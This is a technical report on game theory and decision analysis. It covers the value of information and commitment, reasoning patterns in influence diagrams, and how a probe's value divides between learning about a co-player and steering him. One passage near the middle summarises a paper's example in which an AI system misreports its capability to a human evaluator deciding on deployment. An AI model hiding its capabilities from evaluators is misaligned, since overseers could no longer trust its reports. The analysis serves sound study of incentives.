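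In both the hail and the Chicken examples, the harm depends on someone else's reaction. Abraham Neyman made the general point in 1991 that information hurts a player only because other players know that the player has it. If nobody else knows, the other players' policies stay the same, so the value of information cannot be negative, just as for a single agent. The single-agent formula is therefore correct for a secret observation, but it can be badly wrong for one that the co-player expects.

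When two players' interests are exactly opposed, a player isn't harmed if her co-player knows she will observe him. In the matching game, he already chooses the policy that minimizes her payoff, and giving her more options makes it harder to keep that payoff low. In Chicken, being known to observe can hurt her because both drivers want to avoid a crash. Once he knows that she will see what he does, he can rely on her to swerve.

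An open observation can also help both sides. Suppose the two drivers see the same coin toss, and their custom is that she goes straight on heads and he goes straight on tails, while the other swerves. Neither gains by breaking the custom, and each expects a payoff of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, which is 0.5 more than in the mixed equilibrium. The coin affects nothing on the road, so seeing it would be worth nothing to her if he didn't also see it and act on it.

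### Committing to a policy

In a mechanised game, an agent commits by intervening on its own policy node. This fixes the policy and cuts the arrows into the node, so the agent can no longer respond to what others plan. Mishra and colleagues illustrate this with a game from Letchford and Conitzer. The prober chooses T or B, and the co-player chooses L or R. The prober's payoff comes first in each cell.

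| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The row player does better with T than with B whichever column the column player picks. Without commitment, she therefore plays T, he answers with L, and she gets 2. If she visibly commits to B, he answers with R and she gets 3. She gains from committing to B even though playing it would be a mistake if his choice were fixed.

She can do better still by committing to choose randomly between T and B. If she plays each equally often, R is worth 1 to him and L only 0.5, so he still chooses R and she expects 3.5. Her best commitment is to play T two thirds of the time, which gives her 3.67, assuming he chooses R even though he is then indifferent between L and R. If she plays T slightly less often, he strictly prefers R and she gets almost as much.

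All of this requires that he know about the commitment. If she binds herself to B in secret, he goes on playing L and she gets 1, which is worse than not committing at all. (Mishra and colleagues print 2 for this case, but that is her payoff from T against L.)

Commitment can also hurt a prober. If she visibly commits to heads in the matching game, she loses every time. She can avoid this by committing to a fair coin toss, which leaves her payoff at 0, as before. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved in 2010 that in two-player games, an agent who can commit to any mixture of moves does at least as well as in the equilibria of the simultaneous-move game. Intuitively, she can always commit to the policy she would have followed anyway. The guarantee does not cover a prober who can only commit to single moves.

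Imperfect observation raises a harder problem, which Kyle Bagwell identified in 1995. Suppose the co-player sees the prober's move in the table above but misreads it 10% of the time. If he is certain that she will play B, he has to treat any sign of T as a misreading and play R regardless. But then she can switch to T and get 4. So she cannot play B in any equilibrium without randomisation, however small the error rate, and the only such equilibrium gives her 2.

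If both players randomise, she regains most of the advantage of commitment. In one equilibrium, she plays B about 82% of the time. He plays R when he sees B, and when he sees T he plays L with probability 0.625, which makes her indifferent between T and B. Her expected payoff is 2.875. A small observation error therefore need not destroy the value of commitment, but that value now depends heavily on which equilibrium the players reach. The steering-wheel commitment in Chicken is less vulnerable to such errors, because going straight against a driver who swerves is an equilibrium even if that driver sees nothing.

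### Four reasons to care about a decision

The prober's moves in these examples affect the co-player by different routes. *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* (Pfeffer and Gal, 2007) sorts the possible routes into four *reasoning patterns*, each corresponding to a set of paths in a multi-agent influence diagram. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2012) turns the definitions into a search procedure. The patterns are given below in simplified form, where D is the prober's decision, C is the co-player's, and U_P and U_C are their utilities.

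| Pattern | What the prober's action does | Paths that must exist |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Changes her own utility without going through anyone else's decision | D to U_P, with no decision in between |
| Manipulation | Changes what the co-player's options are worth to him | D to C, C to U_P, and D to U_C by a route that avoids C |
| Signalling | Conveys something she knows and he would like to know | D to C, C to U_P, and open paths from something upstream of D to both U_C and U_P |
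| Revealing-denying | Makes it easier or harder for him to find something out | D to C, C to U_P, and an open path from D to U_C through a collider |

In a game of chicken, going straight first, in full view of the co-player, is manipulation because it directly affects his payoff, since he will crash unless he swerves. In the job market, a worker's degree is a signal because the worker's temperament affects both the firm's profit and how hard the worker finds studying. Revealing-denying does not require the prober to know anything. Suppose she can pay for a survey of a ditch she shares with her neighbour, and he will read the report before deciding whether to work on the ditch. The report is a collider because it depends on both her decision to commission it and the state of the drains. By choosing whether to pay for the survey, she controls how much he knows about the drains when he decides.

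Pfeffer and Gal's main result is that, given an assumption about strategies, at least one of the four patterns holds for any decision where the agent has a reason to prefer one action to another. Conversely, whenever a pattern holds, some choice of probabilities and payoffs gives the agent such a reason. Antos and Pfeffer use this result to simplify games. If a decision has no pattern, they replace it with a random choice and delete the arrows into it, and any equilibrium of the smaller game extends to an equilibrium of the original. Finding the patterns takes time polynomial in the size of the graph, and the simplification can make the search for an equilibrium exponentially faster.

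Pfeffer and Gal assume that all agents play *well-distinguishing* strategies, meaning that no agent acts differently because of information that is irrelevant to its decision. Suppose a clerk earns the same whomever he serves first, but favours customers in red scarves. A customer then has a good reason to care about her scarf, but the scarf doesn't affect the clerk's pay or tell him anything he needs to know, so none of the four patterns holds. The assumption rules out this clerk. It can be applied to any game, since every game has at least one equilibrium in well-distinguishing strategies, but it excludes some behaviour, such as the custom with the coin in Chicken or a neighbour clearing his ditch purely from habit.

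*Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) extends the completeness result to games in which the agents disagree about what game they are playing. Its example is an intelligence agency that may contain two confederates who work against it. The patterns show which members could benefit from passing on false reports and which reports they would falsify, without anyone having to compute an equilibrium. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions in a complex game after receiving advice based on the patterns.

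The four patterns are too coarse to show why a probe benefits the prober. Suppose she clears her half of the ditch, which benefits her neighbour, and he decides how to react. Her action changes the value of his options to him, and his reaction affects her utility by informing her later choice. This meets the conditions for manipulation, even if she wanted only to observe his reaction, not change it.

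Among the other graph criteria for several agents, Koller and Milch's test and Hammond and colleagues' extension of it show which policies and parameters an agent's choice of policy depends on. Mishra and colleagues look for the smallest set of variables that someone would have to intervene on to break such a dependence. If a law sent every worker to university, for example, the firm would have no reason to consider how workers decide whether to study. Such a criterion is useful to a prober who wants to be sure that the co-player will not adapt to her policy. But none of these criteria tests whether seeing or setting a co-player's decision is worth anything once he does adapt. The single-agent tests don't establish this either, because the co-player's move in Chicken passes the information test even though seeing it openly is worth −1.

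### Changing an action, a belief or a policy

Suppose the neighbour clears his half of the ditch in spring after the prober has cleared hers in autumn. If his rule has always been to do in spring whatever she did in autumn, she has changed his *action* but not his rule. If he clears whenever he expects her to clear in spring, and her autumn work has convinced him that she will, she has changed his *belief*. If he has replaced his rule of never touching the ditch with one of clearing it every year, she has changed his *policy*, and he will go on clearing even in years when she does nothing in autumn.

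A mechanised game shows two of these changes directly. If only his action changes, her autumn work affects his spring choice through the arrow between them, and his policy node keeps its value. If his policy changes, the policy node takes a new value.

Beliefs are harder to represent, because the standard diagram assumes that all agents know the game and agree about it. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) drop this assumption in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* and give each agent its own diagram and beliefs about the others' diagrams. In their example, a human evaluator decides whether to deploy an AI system. The evaluator can see how capable the system is and will deploy it if it reports its capability truthfully. The system wrongly believes that the evaluator cannot see its capability and that the evaluator wants to deploy only weak systems. A highly capable system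 therefore reports that it is weak, and the evaluator rejects it. The system gets −1, whereas an honest report would have earned it 1. This outcome is not an equilibrium of the game as either agent sees it.

If someone corrected the system's beliefs about the evaluator, it would report its capability honestly. Its goals would stay the same, but its policy, the rule that maps its capability to a report, would change. A change in an agent's beliefs before it chooses its policy therefore appears as a change in the policy.

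A player can steer another's beliefs by telling the truth. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, study a player who announces some of her future moves and withholds the rest. They trace the idea to earlier work, including a 1990 paper by Kamien, Tauman and Zamir about a "maven", an informed outsider who influences a game by choosing what information to share.

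In the simplest example, the co-player goes left or right, and then the prober replies. Going left gives him 0 or 2, depending on her reply, and going right gives him 1 or 3. He is cautious and compares only the worst cases, so he goes right. She then picks the reply that gives him 3 and her 2. Suppose instead that she truthfully announces beforehand that if he goes left, she will pick the reply that gives him 2 and her 3. His worst case on the left rises from 0 to 2, which is better than his worst case of 1 on the right, so he goes left. She gains 1 and he loses 1 compared with the first outcome, even though his guaranteed payoff has risen from 1 to 2.

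Artemov and Prud'homme prove that few announcements are needed even in long games. If the two players alternate and each makes n choices between two options, the prober needs at most n announcements to bring about any outcome that announcements can achieve, although the game has 4ⁿ possible endings. Announcements cannot achieve every outcome. If the two payoffs on the left were swapped, so that her announced reply gave him 0, he would stay on the right.

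The method relies on his caution. If he could work out from her payoffs how she would reply, he would already expect 2 on the left and 3 on the right. He would go right and learn nothing new from her announcement. Artemov and Prud'homme suggest that the mechanism may extend to other decision rules, but their theorem covers only a player who judges each option by its worst case.

Whether a change in the co-player counts as a change of belief or of policy depends on how much the modeller includes in the policy. If the neighbour has the same payoffs as the prober, clearing is better for him whenever he thinks she is more likely than not to clear. If that rule is his policy, it is the same after the autumn as before, and only his estimate of the probability that she will clear has changed. A modeller who records only what he does each spring would say that he has switched policies. Similarly,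 a co-player that runs a learning algorithm can behave differently from round to round while the algorithm stays the same. Anyone who claims that a probe changed the co-player's policy therefore has to specify what the policy takes as its input.

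## How can the value of one probe be divided between learning and steering?

Even if a modeller has settled what counts as the co-player's policy, the graph tests can't show how much of the prober's gain comes from learning that policy and how much from changing it, because they don't measure the strength of incentives. Everitt and colleagues point out that causal diagrams also struggle to express causal relationships that change over time, as happens when a probe alters how a co-player responds.

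### A graph test for two decisions

The single-decision tests have another limitation, because a probe involves two decisions. The prober first decides whether to probe, and later decides what to do after seeing the reaction. In the diagram of the two farmers' ditch, these are the autumn decision A and the spring decision D. A affects the neighbour's reaction R, which the prober observes before choosing D.

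*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proves a test for whether information has value in diagrams with several decisions. A diagram is *soluble* if the agent can work out the best rule for each decision without knowing what rules it followed at the earlier ones. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done always meets this condition, but a prober who had forgotten by spring whether she cleared her half in autumn would not. If she found her neighbour's half clean, she wouldn't know whether she had prompted him, so what she should conclude would depend on how often she clears in autumn.

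We apply the single-decision information test to each information link in turn and delete any link that fails. Deleting one link can make another useless, so we repeat the process until every remaining link passes. The order of deletion does not affect the result.

Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this procedure in 2000 and proved that the deleted links are worthless. Conversely, van Merwijk and colleagues proved that if a link for observing a chance node survives, some choice of probabilities and payoffs makes it valuable. The proof for a single decision does not extend to several decisions, because the second decision alone may be enough to obtain a payoff meant to reward the first for using an observation. They therefore give each decision its own task and let the first decision determine which piece of information the second one receives, so that the payoff can depend on both tasks.

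The converse does not hold for an agent's memory of its own earlier decisions. The link representing that memory can pass the test and still have no value, because an agent that always makes the same first move does not need to remember it.

In the ditch diagram, the link from R to D survives because the path R ← T → C → U is open. Deleting the arrow from A to C represents a *frozen co-player*, whose later behaviour is the same as it would have been without the probe. The link survives that deletion too, so the test gives the same result whether or not the probe steers. The test also treats the co-player's choices as chance events. Van Merwijk and colleagues leave multi-agent diagrams, and a multi-decision test for the value of control, to future work.

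### Four values for one probe

For a numerical example, we can add a trial round to the coordination game. In that game, the prober gets 4 if both players choose A, 2 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and her co-player is equally likely to be an A-type or a B-type. In the trial, which has no payoff, she openly plays A and he plays the choice that fits his type. Before the real round, a B-type who has been through the trial switches to A with probability s, and she can't see whether he has switched.

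We then compare her expected payoff in the real round under four conditions:

- **No probe.** She chooses A blind and expects 2.
- **Reaction seen, co-player frozen.** She sees what he does in the trial, and he then plays as if there had been no trial. She matches his choice and expects 3.
- **Co-player changed, reaction unseen.** The trial affects him, but she doesn't see what he did in it. She chooses A and gets 4 from every A-type and from every B-type who switches, so she expects 2 + 2s.
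- **Both.** She sees his reaction, and he may then switch. This is the actual probe.

In the last case, she chooses A if he played A in the trial, and gets 4. If he played B, choosing A is worth 4s to her and choosing B is worth 2(1 − s). Each type is equally likely, so the probe gives her

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × max(4s, 2(1 − s)) = 2 + max(2s, 1 − s).

After seeing B in the trial, she should choose B only if 2(1 − s) is greater than 4s, that is, when s is below one third. The cut-off is the same as for an imperfect hint in the original game, because playing B in the trial is a hint that is right with probability 1 − s.

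| s | No probe | Seen, frozen | Changed, unseen | Both | Gain from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The probe only lets her see his choice in advance when s is 0, and it is as good as setting his choice when s is 1. As s increases from 0 to 1, the probe's value first falls and then rises.

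When s is above one third, she plays A whatever he did in the trial, so seeing his reaction adds nothing to steering. Below one third, his reaction still guides her choice, but steering makes it less reliable. At s = 0.2, she responds to a B-type by choosing B, but one time in five he has moved to A and she gets 0. The probe is then worth 0.2 less to her than seeing the reaction of a co-player who does not move. Even above one third, steering leaves her worse off until s reaches one half, although it only moves him towards the choice she likes best.

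The loss arises because he switches without her knowing. If she could see whether he had switched, she would expect 3 + s, and steering would never hurt her.

### Why the order of counting matters

At s = 0.8, the probe raises her expected payoff from 2 to 3.6. If we count learning first, seeing the reaction of a frozen co-player raises her payoff from 2 to 3, and letting him change raises it to 3.6, so learning gets 1 and steering gets 0.6. If we count steering first, his change alone raises her payoff from 2 to 3.6 and seeing the reaction adds nothing, so steering gets the whole 1.6.

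| | Learning, s = 0.2 | Steering, s = 0.2 | Learning, s = 0.8 | Steering, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning counted first | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Steering counted first | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The two orders give different splits because learning and steering solve the same problem, her failure to coordinate with B-types. Whichever we count second therefore adds less than it would if counted first.

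The last row is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average of what they add over every order in which the members could join. The shares always add up to the total, and neither effect gains from being counted first or second. But the average may not correspond to anything the prober wants to know. At s = 0.8, seeing the reaction is worth 1 if he is frozen and 0 if he is not, so its Shapley value of 0.5 is not what it is worth in either case.

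The separate differences are still useful for practical decisions. At s = 0.8, a secret look at her co-player's type is worth 1 to the prober if there is no trial. Having someone else run the trial while she is away is worth 1.6. If she is going to run the trial anyway, watching his reaction is worth nothing. If she is going to watch anyway, it is worth 0.6 to her to face a co-player whom the trial can change instead of one it can't.

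Some definitions already imply an order for counting learning and steering. The definition of the value of information counts steering first, because a prober who can't see the reaction can still run the trial to steer. Under this definition, the reaction is worth 0.4 when s is 0.2 and 0 when s is 0.8, even though the graph is the same in both cases.

This four-value division is an illustration, not an established measure, but researchers in several fields have had to make similar divisions.

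### Direct and indirect effects

Medical statisticians face this problem when a treatment works by more than one route. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, first published in 2001) considers a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The *natural direct effect* is the change in outcome if patients receive the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have without it. The *natural indirect effect* is the change if they do not receive the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have with it.

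Pearl also applies the two effects to business rivals. A firm considering whether to conceal a decision from a competitor needs to know the decision's natural direct effect, which excludes the competitor's reaction. It needs to know the natural indirect effect if it is considering bluffing the competitor into believing that the firm has made the decision.

For the probe, the co-player's later choice takes the place of the aspirin. The natural direct effect is the gain from seeing the reaction of a frozen co-player, which is 1. The natural indirect effect is the gain from changing him without seeing the reaction, which is 1.6 at s = 0.8. They add up to 2.6, but the whole probe is worth only 1.6.

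Pearl proves that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. To find the reverse indirect effect here, we let the prober run the trial and see the reaction, but return the co-player to the state he would have been in without the trial. Her payoff changes by 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, so the total effect is 1 − (−0.6) = 1.6. In linear models, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. The probe isn't linear, because the prober chooses the better of two actions and the change in the co-player can alter which one is better.

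Statisticians call an effect "pure" if it leaves out the interaction between the two routes and "total" if it includes it (*Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects*, 2024). At s = 0.8, learning has a pure effect of 1 and a total effect of 0, while steering has a pure effect of 1.6 and a total effect of 0.6. Either order of counting adds the pure effect of the first route to the total effect of the second.

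Another option is to report the interaction separately. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a method by VanderWeele that splits an effect into four parts. With the frozen co-player's behaviour as the reference point, one part is zero, and the others are 1 for learning alone, 1.6 for steering alone and −1 for their interaction. At s = 0.2 they are 1, 0.4 and −0.6. Unlike the Shapley average, these figures show how much the two gains overlap.

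The interaction can also be positive. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins and then works with them to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can fight the disease alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

A probe can work in the same way. Suppose the co-player has no type and tosses a coin before every choice, but after a trial he repeats whatever he did in it. If the trial doesn't change him, the prober learns nothing about his next toss from seeing it, and she expects 2. If the trial changes him but she doesn't see it, she doesn't know which choice he will repeat, and she again expects 2. If it changes him and she sees it, she knows his next choice and expects 3. The gain of 1 requires both learning and steering, so whichever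 effect is counted second gets all of it.

The comparison with medicine leaves out the prober's ability to change her plans. The instrumental control incentive, which also rests on a natural indirect effect, holds the agent's policy fixed. It is defined for a single decision, but we can apply it to the probe by also fixing the prober's rule for the later decision. At s = 0.8, her best rule is always to play A. If we freeze the co-player and she keeps to that rule, her payoff falls from 3.6 to 2, so his change is worth 1.6 to her. If she knows that he is frozen, she can match his choice and get 3, which makes his change worth only 0.6. At s = 0.2, her best rule is already to match what she saw, so both methods give −0.2. Anyone who measures the value of steering by freezing the co-player therefore has to specify whether the prober knows he is frozen.

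The frozen value is also hard to measure, because nobody can probe a person and observe how the same person would have behaved without the probe. Pearl notes that an ordinary experiment with a treated and an untreated group generally can't estimate a natural direct effect. The estimate becomes possible if the experimenter can measure the background variables that link the mediator to the outcome.

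In the coordination game, the co-player's type would be enough. Some B-types don't switch after the trial, and the prober's results from playing B against them show what she would get from a B-type the trial had not affected. This fails if every B-type switches, because there are then no such cases.

### Dual control

Engineers have studied a related problem since 1960, when Alexander Feldbaum began publishing his work on *dual control*. A controller operating an uncertain process has to direct it towards a goal while disturbing it enough to learn how it works. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) equates this with what machine-learning researchers call Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes its own future observations into account when it plans. Engineers use "probing" only for the part of an action's effect that provides information, but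 a probe in this report may also steer.

*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) formally defines an action as having a *dual effect* if it can change the agent's uncertainty about something hidden, as measured, for example, by the variance of a quantity or the entropy of a category. The trial in the coordination game has a dual effect because it reduces the prober's uncertainty about the co-player's type from one bit to zero.

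*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) approximates the expected cost of an action as the sum of three terms. The deterministic term is the cost if the controller's best guesses are correct. The *caution* term is the cost of uncertainty that the current action can't remove but can make more or less harmful. The *probing* term is the cost of the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions. The controller can reduce that uncertainty by experimenting now.

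In Bar-Shalom and Tse's example, a controller tries to keep a quantity near zero over two periods without knowing how strongly the quantity responds to its input. A large first input is risky because its effect is uncertain, but it also reveals more about the response. In one case, the deterministic term alone gives an input of 2.53. Adding the other two terms reduces this to 1.33, because the need for caution outweighs the benefit of probing. They found by simulation that the best input was 1.63.

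Probing matters most in another case, where the controller's best guess is that its input has no effect. Four other methods chose an input of zero, so they learned nothing about the response, and their average cost was 24.1. The method with the probing term chose 2.40 and had a cost of 18.7, close to the optimum of 17.6. In the first case, however, its cost was 17.35, slightly more than the 17.24 of a simpler method that doesn't plan for what it will learn.

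These terms don't correspond to learning and steering. The input changes the quantity but not how strongly the quantity responds to it, so the process stays the same while the controller learns about it. Steering a co-player is more like changing the strength of the response. An engineer could represent this by making the co-player's disposition part of the hidden state and letting the input affect it. The probing term would still measure only the loss from the remaining uncertainty, so the gain from changing the co-player would appear elsewhere in the sum.

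An action can also reduce uncertainty without providing useful information. Control theorists call a controller *certainty equivalent* if it can safely treat its best estimate of the state as the truth. The classical theory held that a controller can do this only when its actions have no dual effect. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) reports that Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in the proof and gave a counterexample. Similarly, in the coordination game at s = 0.8, the trial removes all doubt about the co-player's type, but the prober's best choice doesn't depend on that type.

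This affects how engineers design probing agents. Exact dual control is usually too hard to compute, so they use approximations. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* distinguishes *explicit* methods, which add a separate reward for gathering information, from *implicit* ones, which do not. An explicit reward for reducing uncertainty about the co-player's type would be the same at s = 0.2 and s = 0.8. But if we count steering first, the information is worth 0.4 in one case and nothing in the other.

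Robotics researchers often avoid dividing a probe's value between learning and steering by assuming that the other agent's policy stays fixed. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) simulate an autonomous car travelling ahead of a human driver who would like to go faster. The car first tests how fast the driver wants to go, choosing the actions it expects to change its belief most. After 50 seconds, its most likely estimate was 23.56 metres per second, and the true figure was 25. A car that only watched estimated 19.86, because the driver was stuck behind it. In a separate stage, the car uses what it has learned to get fast drivers to change lanes by slowing down in front of them.

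Wang and colleagues assume that the driver's preferences stay the same. Under that assumption, the testing stage is valuable only for what it reveals about the driver, and any gain from influencing the driver comes in the later stage. If the tests made the driver more cautious, the car would wrongly treat the new behaviour as a lasting preference and count the effect of its own influence as something it had learned.

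Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, make a similar assumption, that the person keeps the same goal and policy throughout the task. Their robot steers the person towards situations in which different goals call for different next actions. A cook making pancakes and a cook making muffins both begin by mixing batter, for example, so the robot learns little about the goal from watching that step. The robot does influence what the person does next, but because the policy is assumed to be fixed, the calculation leaves out any gain from changing it.

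### Learning and steering in prediction

The closest published counterpart to the four-value division comes from the study of predictions that affect the outcomes being predicted. For example, when a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that such a platform can predict well either by *learning* what people already do or by *steering* them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

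Let R(m, n) be the error of model m when people are responding to model n. If a platform replaces an old model with a new one, the error of the new model is

R(new, new) = R(new, old) + [R(new, new) − R(new, old)].

The first term measures how well the new model fits people as they were, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner associate reducing it with learning. The bracket measures steering, the change in error when people respond to the new model. The formula is true by definition, and learning is counted first.

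Suppose the old model predicts that nobody will watch a certain video, but 40% of visitors watch it, so its error is 40%. The new model predicts that everyone will watch. It would be wrong about 60% of the original visitors, but once the platform displays the video prominently, 90% watch it and the error falls to 10%. If we count learning first, learning raises the error by 20 percentage points and steering lowers it by 50. If we count steering first, steering raises the error by 50 points, because the old model is wrong about the 90% who now watch, and learning then lowers it by 80. The error falls by 30 points in total either way, but the order determines which effect gets the credit and which looks harmful.

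In this example, a platform that only learns, by repeatedly retraining on current data, would never adopt the new model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that results from using it. The old model is stable because when 40% of visitors watch, predicting that nobody will is the better guess. Replacing a stable model therefore can't reduce the error on current data, so if we count learning first, any improvement must come from steering.

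In the basic version of performative prediction theory, people's behaviour depends only on the model currently in use, so restoring the old model would also restore the old behaviour. Probing differs because a co-player who picks up a habit during a trial can keep it afterwards.

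## Under what conditions does a probe pay mainly because it steers?

The prober only has to learn a co-player's type once, but a habit he picks up in a trial can benefit her in every later round. If the two keep playing, the gain from steering can therefore outgrow the gain from information. To see how quickly, we extend the coordination game to n real rounds after the trial.

The payoffs (4 for matching on A, 2 for matching on B, 0 otherwise) and the two equally likely types stay the same. After the trial, a B-type switches permanently to A with probability s = 0.8. Nothing else she does affects him, and she sees his move after each round.

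Without the trial, she chooses A in the first round and expects 2. His move then reveals his type, so she matches him from the second round on and expects 3 per round, for a total of 2 + 3(n − 1) = 3n − 1. If she learns his type from the trial but he is frozen, she expects 3 in every round, or 3n in total. The information is worth 1 however many rounds follow, because it only removes the risk of a mismatch in the first round.

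If the trial also changes him, an A-type still gives her 4 per round. Against a B-type, she chooses A in the first round and expects 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. She then sees whether he has switched, so she expects 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 in each later round. Her average total over the two types is 3.8n − 0.2, which is 0.8n − 0.2 more than with a frozen co-player.

| Real rounds | No probe | Reaction seen, frozen | Actual probe | Information | Steering |
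|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 7.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 14 | 15 | 18.8 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 29 | 30 | 37.8 | 1 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 299 | 300 | 379.8 | 1 | 79.8 |

We calculated these figures by counting information first. If we count steering first, it accounts for the whole gain of 0.8n + 0.8, because a prober who didn't see the co-player's reaction would still choose A in the first round and then learn from his move. The order determines which effect looks larger when there is only one real round, but steering is larger in either order when there are two or more. Over ten rounds, a trial that reduced her payoff by 5 would still be worth running, but not if the co-player were frozen.

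### Changing one condition at a time

Six conditions produce this result. The table below starts from the ten-round game and changes one condition in each row, again counting information first.

| Condition | Change to the ten-round game | Information | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six hold | none | 1 | 7.8 |
| He updates on the probe | B-types never switch | 1 | 0 |
| The change lasts | he goes back to B after one round, as she expects | 1 | 0.6 |
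| Many rounds follow | only one round follows | 1 | 0.6 |
| His type is known or will show itself | she sees no moves or payoffs until the end | 10 | 6 |
| Her payoff depends strongly on his choice | matching on A pays 2, the same as matching on B | 1 | −0.2 |
| The change runs in her favour | the trial turns A-types into B-types instead | 1 | −8.4 |

A co-player who updates only weakly may not be worth steering. At s = 0.2, steering adds 0.2n − 0.4 to the prober's total, where n is the number of rounds that follow. This is a loss if one round follows and zero if two follow, and it exceeds the value of the information only if at least eight follow.

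If a B-type who has switched goes back to B after k rounds, and she knows when to expect it, steering adds 0.8k − 0.2, so k replaces n. If he goes back without warning, she chooses A once too often and loses 0.8 on average. A change that lasts only one round then leaves her 0.2 worse off than if he had never changed. However, *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) points out that one early deviation can alter what the other players observe later, and so alter their play long afterwards, even if each remembers only a few rounds. For example, if two players each copy the other's last move, one changed move at the start is copied back and forth for the rest of the game.

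Only the rounds the prober will play against this co-player count towards n. If she meets a new co-player every round, she has to steer each one separately, so n is 1.

If she saw neither his moves nor her own payoffs until the end, not knowing his type would lower her expected payoff in every round, and both values would grow with n. Information would be worth 10 if we counted it first and nothing if we counted it second, so we could not determine which effect matters more by making the game longer. If she already knew that he was a B-type, she would learn nothing new about his type from his reaction in the trial, and the trial's whole value of 15.6 would come from steering.

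Now suppose matching on A pays h, where h is at least 2. Information is still worth 1, but steering is worth 0.4(h − 2)n − 0.2. When h is 2, she doesn't care which choice they match on, so his switching only makes his first move harder to predict. When h is 10, steering is worth 31.8 over ten rounds.

She has a reason not to probe if the probe would have a strong and lasting influence against her interests. If the trial turned A-types into B-types with probability 0.8, the change would reduce her payoff by 8.4 over ten rounds, more than the 1 she would gain from information.

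The example also assumes that she needs the trial to steer him. Suppose instead that a B-type reacts the same way to the first A he sees her play, whether in the trial or in a real round. She was going to choose A in the first round anyway, so without the trial he switches from the second round on with probability 0.8, and her total over n rounds is 3.8n − 2 when n is at least two. The trial is then worth only 1.8, however large n is. Steering him is still worth a great deal, but she gets most of that value through ordinary play.

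### Co-players that learn from every round

A *learning co-player* updates his policy on what happens in the interaction, so every move the prober makes may act as a small probe. Much of the theory of such interactions concerns *no-regret* learners. A player's regret is the difference between what his best single action would have earned against the moves that the other side actually made, and what he did earn:

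Regret(n) = max_b Σ u(a_t, b) − Σ u(a_t, b_t),

where a_t is the prober's move in round t, b_t is the co-player's, and u is his payoff. An algorithm is no-regret if its expected regret grows more slowly than n whatever the other side does, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The formula holds her moves fixed while it varies his, so it may offer less protection against a clever opponent than it seems to. As Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) point out in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, it gives little information about how she might choose her sequence of moves strategically. She may give up some reward now to change how he responds later.

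Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, measure how much she can gain in this way by comparing her average payoff with the *Stackelberg value*, the most she could get in a single round by visibly committing to a mixture of moves before the co-player chooses his best response. They prove that her average payoff can get as close as she likes to this value against any no-regret learner, given enough rounds and provided each of his actions is strictly best against some mixture of hers. She plays the same mixture every round, and he learns to respond to it without her having to announce a commitment.

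The game from Letchford and Conitzer shows how this works. She plays T or B, and he plays L or R. She gains 2 whenever he plays R instead of L, and loses 1 whenever she plays B instead of T. He earns 1 from L when she plays T, 2 from R when she plays B, and nothing otherwise. She gets 2 without commitment. Her Stackelberg value is 3.67, which she gets by committing to play T two thirds of the time.

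At exactly two thirds he is indifferent and could play L without regret, so she leaves a margin δ below two thirds. Each round in which he plays L then costs him 3δ. If his regret is at most √n, he can play L in at most √n/3δ rounds, and each of them costs her 2. Compared with getting 3.67 every round, she loses at most

δn + 2√n/3δ.

With the best choice of δ, this is about 1.63 × n^(3/4). Her average is at most 0.16 below the Stackelberg value over 10,000 rounds, and at most 0.05 below it over a million.

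All of her gain here comes from steering. T is her better move whichever action he picks, so knowing his next move in advance would be worth nothing to her. To keep the gain, she has to keep steering, because he would drift back to L if she returned to playing T every time.

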